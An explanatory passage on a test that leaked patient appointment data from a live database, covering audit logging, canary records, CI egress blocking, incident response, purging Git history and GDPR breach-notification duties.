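Suppose the booking system, its tests and a coding agent all log in to the live database as `clinic_app`. The log then records thousands of appointment reads by that role each day, and the leaking test adds one more. If all three connect through the same connection pool, they also share a client address.

A read of 40,000 rows might still stand out, but with a shared role the team couldn't tell who made it. An application name in the log doesn't solve this, because the connecting program sets the name. The name helps link an entry to a CI run but, like the name of the test, it is unverified.

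### Planting a patient who doesn't exist

A canary record is a fake record, planted among real ones, that no legitimate work should use. The booking company could invent a patient with an unusual surname and an email address on a domain that the company owns and uses for nothing else. The patient's only appointment should be in the past so that the system doesn't send a reminder to the fake address. The company could also create a fake clinic, number 999, with several such patients.

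An alert on the query log works only if the query names the canary, because the log contains the text of the query and not the rows it returned. `SELECT * FROM appointments` can fetch the fake patient without the log mentioning it. The fake clinic helps because a test that uses the restricted role to copy one clinic after another will eventually set the current clinic to 999, and the company can watch the log for that number. If the program passes the number separately from the query, pgAudit has to log those values too.

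Mail to the fake address is stronger evidence, because it means somebody has used a copy of the data. But an unread report file on a laptop never causes mail. The company can find copies sooner by automatically searching CI logs, artifacts and new commits for the address. Searching for one exact address causes far fewer false alarms than flagging everything that looks like an email.

A legitimate test can set off the query alert. For example, a test might count every clinic's appointments after a migration to confirm that none have disappeared. Its query includes clinic 999, the canary, so it triggers the alert even though the test outputs only numbers. The alert therefore doesn't prove that anyone's data left the database.

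The company could give that test its own role, which can read only the clinic column, and exempt the role from the alert. It could also configure pgAudit to log only queries that read patients' names. In pgAudit's example, auditing a table's password column logs a query for passwords but not a query for names. A plain `count(*)` names no column, so the company should check whether pgAudit logs it before relying on this.

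No published study seems to measure how often canary records reveal leaks from tests, but the chance that a leaked copy contains a canary can be estimated. If *c* canaries are placed at random among *N* records, a copy of *k* records has a chance of about 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*c* of including at least one. With 25 canaries among 40,000 appointments, a copy of the whole table includes them all, while a random copy of 1,000 appointments has a 47% chance of including one, and a copy of 100 has a 6% chance. Raising the chance to 90% for 1,000 appointments would take about 91 canaries.

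Real queries don't pick rows at random, either. A developer or agent who asks for ten rows usually gets the first ten the database reaches, which may be the same ten every time. Canaries are therefore much better at revealing bulk copying than at revealing a quick look at a few patients.

### Connections out of CI

An isolation check usually needs to connect only to the test database. The CI job can download its packages first and then run the tests with all other outbound connections blocked. If the tests need an outside service, the team can allow that specific address. Recording connections for a week or two before blocking any should show which ones the tests use.

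A blocked connection should raise an alert that shows the job and the address. The cause may be harmless, such as a new package that checks for updates, but somebody should find out what the test was trying to send. An alert on the amount of data sent helps catch leaks to permitted addresses. A copy of all the appointments, at about 8 megabytes, would stand out in a job that normally sends a few test results.

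These limits don't cover every way data can leave. The CI service has to receive the job's log and artifacts, so patients' names can leave through either. A list of permitted addresses also doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted site. The PixelLeak screenshots went to GitHub, which many development teams have to allow.

### Stop the job, revoke the credential, keep the logs

Suppose the booking company receives an alert about the 40,000 rows an hour after the test ran. The order in which it responds matters, because some steps destroy what later steps need.

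The company should first cancel the job if it is still running and disable the test, so that the next code change doesn't run it again. The company shouldn't delete the run, because its log shows what the test printed.

The next step is to revoke the credential that the test used. In PostgreSQL, changing the password doesn't close open connections, so an administrator has to end those separately. If the test read the password from a file or a CI secret, other programs may have read it too. The audit log can show whether the same role made other unusual reads.

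Then it should save the database log, the CI log, any network records and the coding agent's session record before they expire. Database logs may not last long. One example in PostgreSQL's manual overwrites them after seven days. The saved copies may contain patients' details, so only the investigators should have access, and they should delete the copies when the investigation ends.

### Find every copy

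The test's code and its CI configuration show where to start looking:

- **Repository:** Searching only the current files would miss a fixture that a later commit removed. The command `git log --all -S` followed by a piece of text finds commits that added or removed that text.
- **Artifacts and caches:** A CI cache saves folders from one run to speed up the next, so a report file in a cached folder can reappear in later runs.
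- **Error tracker:** Crash reports from the time of the run may contain values from the appointments.
- **AI conversation:** The provider may have a copy, and so may the session record on the developer's machine.

A canary's email address is a good search term for all of these, since it should appear nowhere outside the live database and its backups. Laptop backups and downloaded artifacts are harder to search, so the company has to ask the people who had access.

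Most copies are easy to delete once somebody finds them. A copy in the repository is not.

### Why deleting the file isn't enough

Because Git keeps old versions of every file, a developer removing a committed report file has to rewrite the commit that added it and every later one. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends git-filter-repo, a tool that removes a file from all branches. If the file ever had another name or location, the developer has to specify that too. The developer then overwrites the repository on GitHub with the new history.

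Even then, the data may survive in colleagues' clones (full copies of the repository), forks (copies under other GitHub accounts), pages GitHub cached, and pull requests that refer to the old commits. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?*, a chapter in a handbook on research practice, warns that, for the same reason, deleting the entire repository doesn't fix the problem either.

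Developers can't overwrite the pull request references, because GitHub makes them read-only. They have to ask GitHub Support, which can remove the references and cached pages and delete the stored data. Support can't remove the data from anyone's clone, and fork owners have to remove it from their forks.

If a colleague with an old clone pulls the rewritten history and then pushes, the appointments return to the repository. The rewrite can also draw attention to the data, because anyone with an old clone can compare the two histories and see what was removed. The company should therefore arrange for everyone to replace their clones before it overwrites anything.

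GitHub says that revoking a leaked password may be enough, without rewriting the repository's Git history. That doesn't work for a patient's reason for visiting a clinic, because nobody can change it after it leaks. GitHub Support only helps remove data when new credentials wouldn't remove the risk, and leaked appointment records should meet that condition.

### Count the people

The 40,000 figure in the audit log refers to appointments, and many patients have more than one. To count patients, someone already authorized to read the live data can count the distinct patient identifiers for each clinic without printing names. If the investigators saved the report file, they should use that instead, because patients may have joined or left since the test ran.

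The company also needs to know which fields leaked and who could have read them. Appointment times in a private log that three developers could open are much less serious than names and reasons for visits in a public repository.

### Is it a breach, and who has to know?

The GDPR covers accidents as well as theft. *What is a personal data breach?*, from the Polish data protection authority (UODO), defines a breach as a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully destroys, loses or alters personal data or lets someone see it without authorisation. UODO adds that the breach must result from a violation of rules on the security of personal data.

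The leaking clinic test probably meets this definition if its output reached anyone who wasn't allowed to see the appointments, even if its author only wanted to check isolation. The case is less clear if the file stayed on the laptop of an administrator who could already read the appointments.

An organisation's duty to report a breach depends on its role. The clinics are probably controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, and the booking company is probably a processor, which handles the data for them. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, a processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and must give reasons if it takes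 longer.

So the booking company doesn't have 72 hours to investigate before it contacts the 25 clinics. The 72 hours start when a controller becomes aware of the breach, not when the test ran, so the report of a leak that nobody noticed for three weeks isn't automatically late.

A controller doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. A clinic might rely on this exception if the appointments appeared only in a private CI log, the company deleted the log within an hour, and access records show that nobody opened it. The clinic's case is much weaker without those records. EDPB's *Personal data breaches* says organisations must document breaches, so the clinic should write down its reasons for not notifying.

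According to the European Commission, patients must also be told if the breach is likely to put them at high risk and nobody has mitigated that risk. Names and reasons for clinic visits in a public log would very likely put them at high risk, because they reveal people's health and the company can't recall the copies.

These rules may change. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council of the EU backed a proposal that would require notifying the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would allow 96 hours to do so. But according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published in late November, negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its position. For now, the 72-hour rule and the lower threshold still apply.
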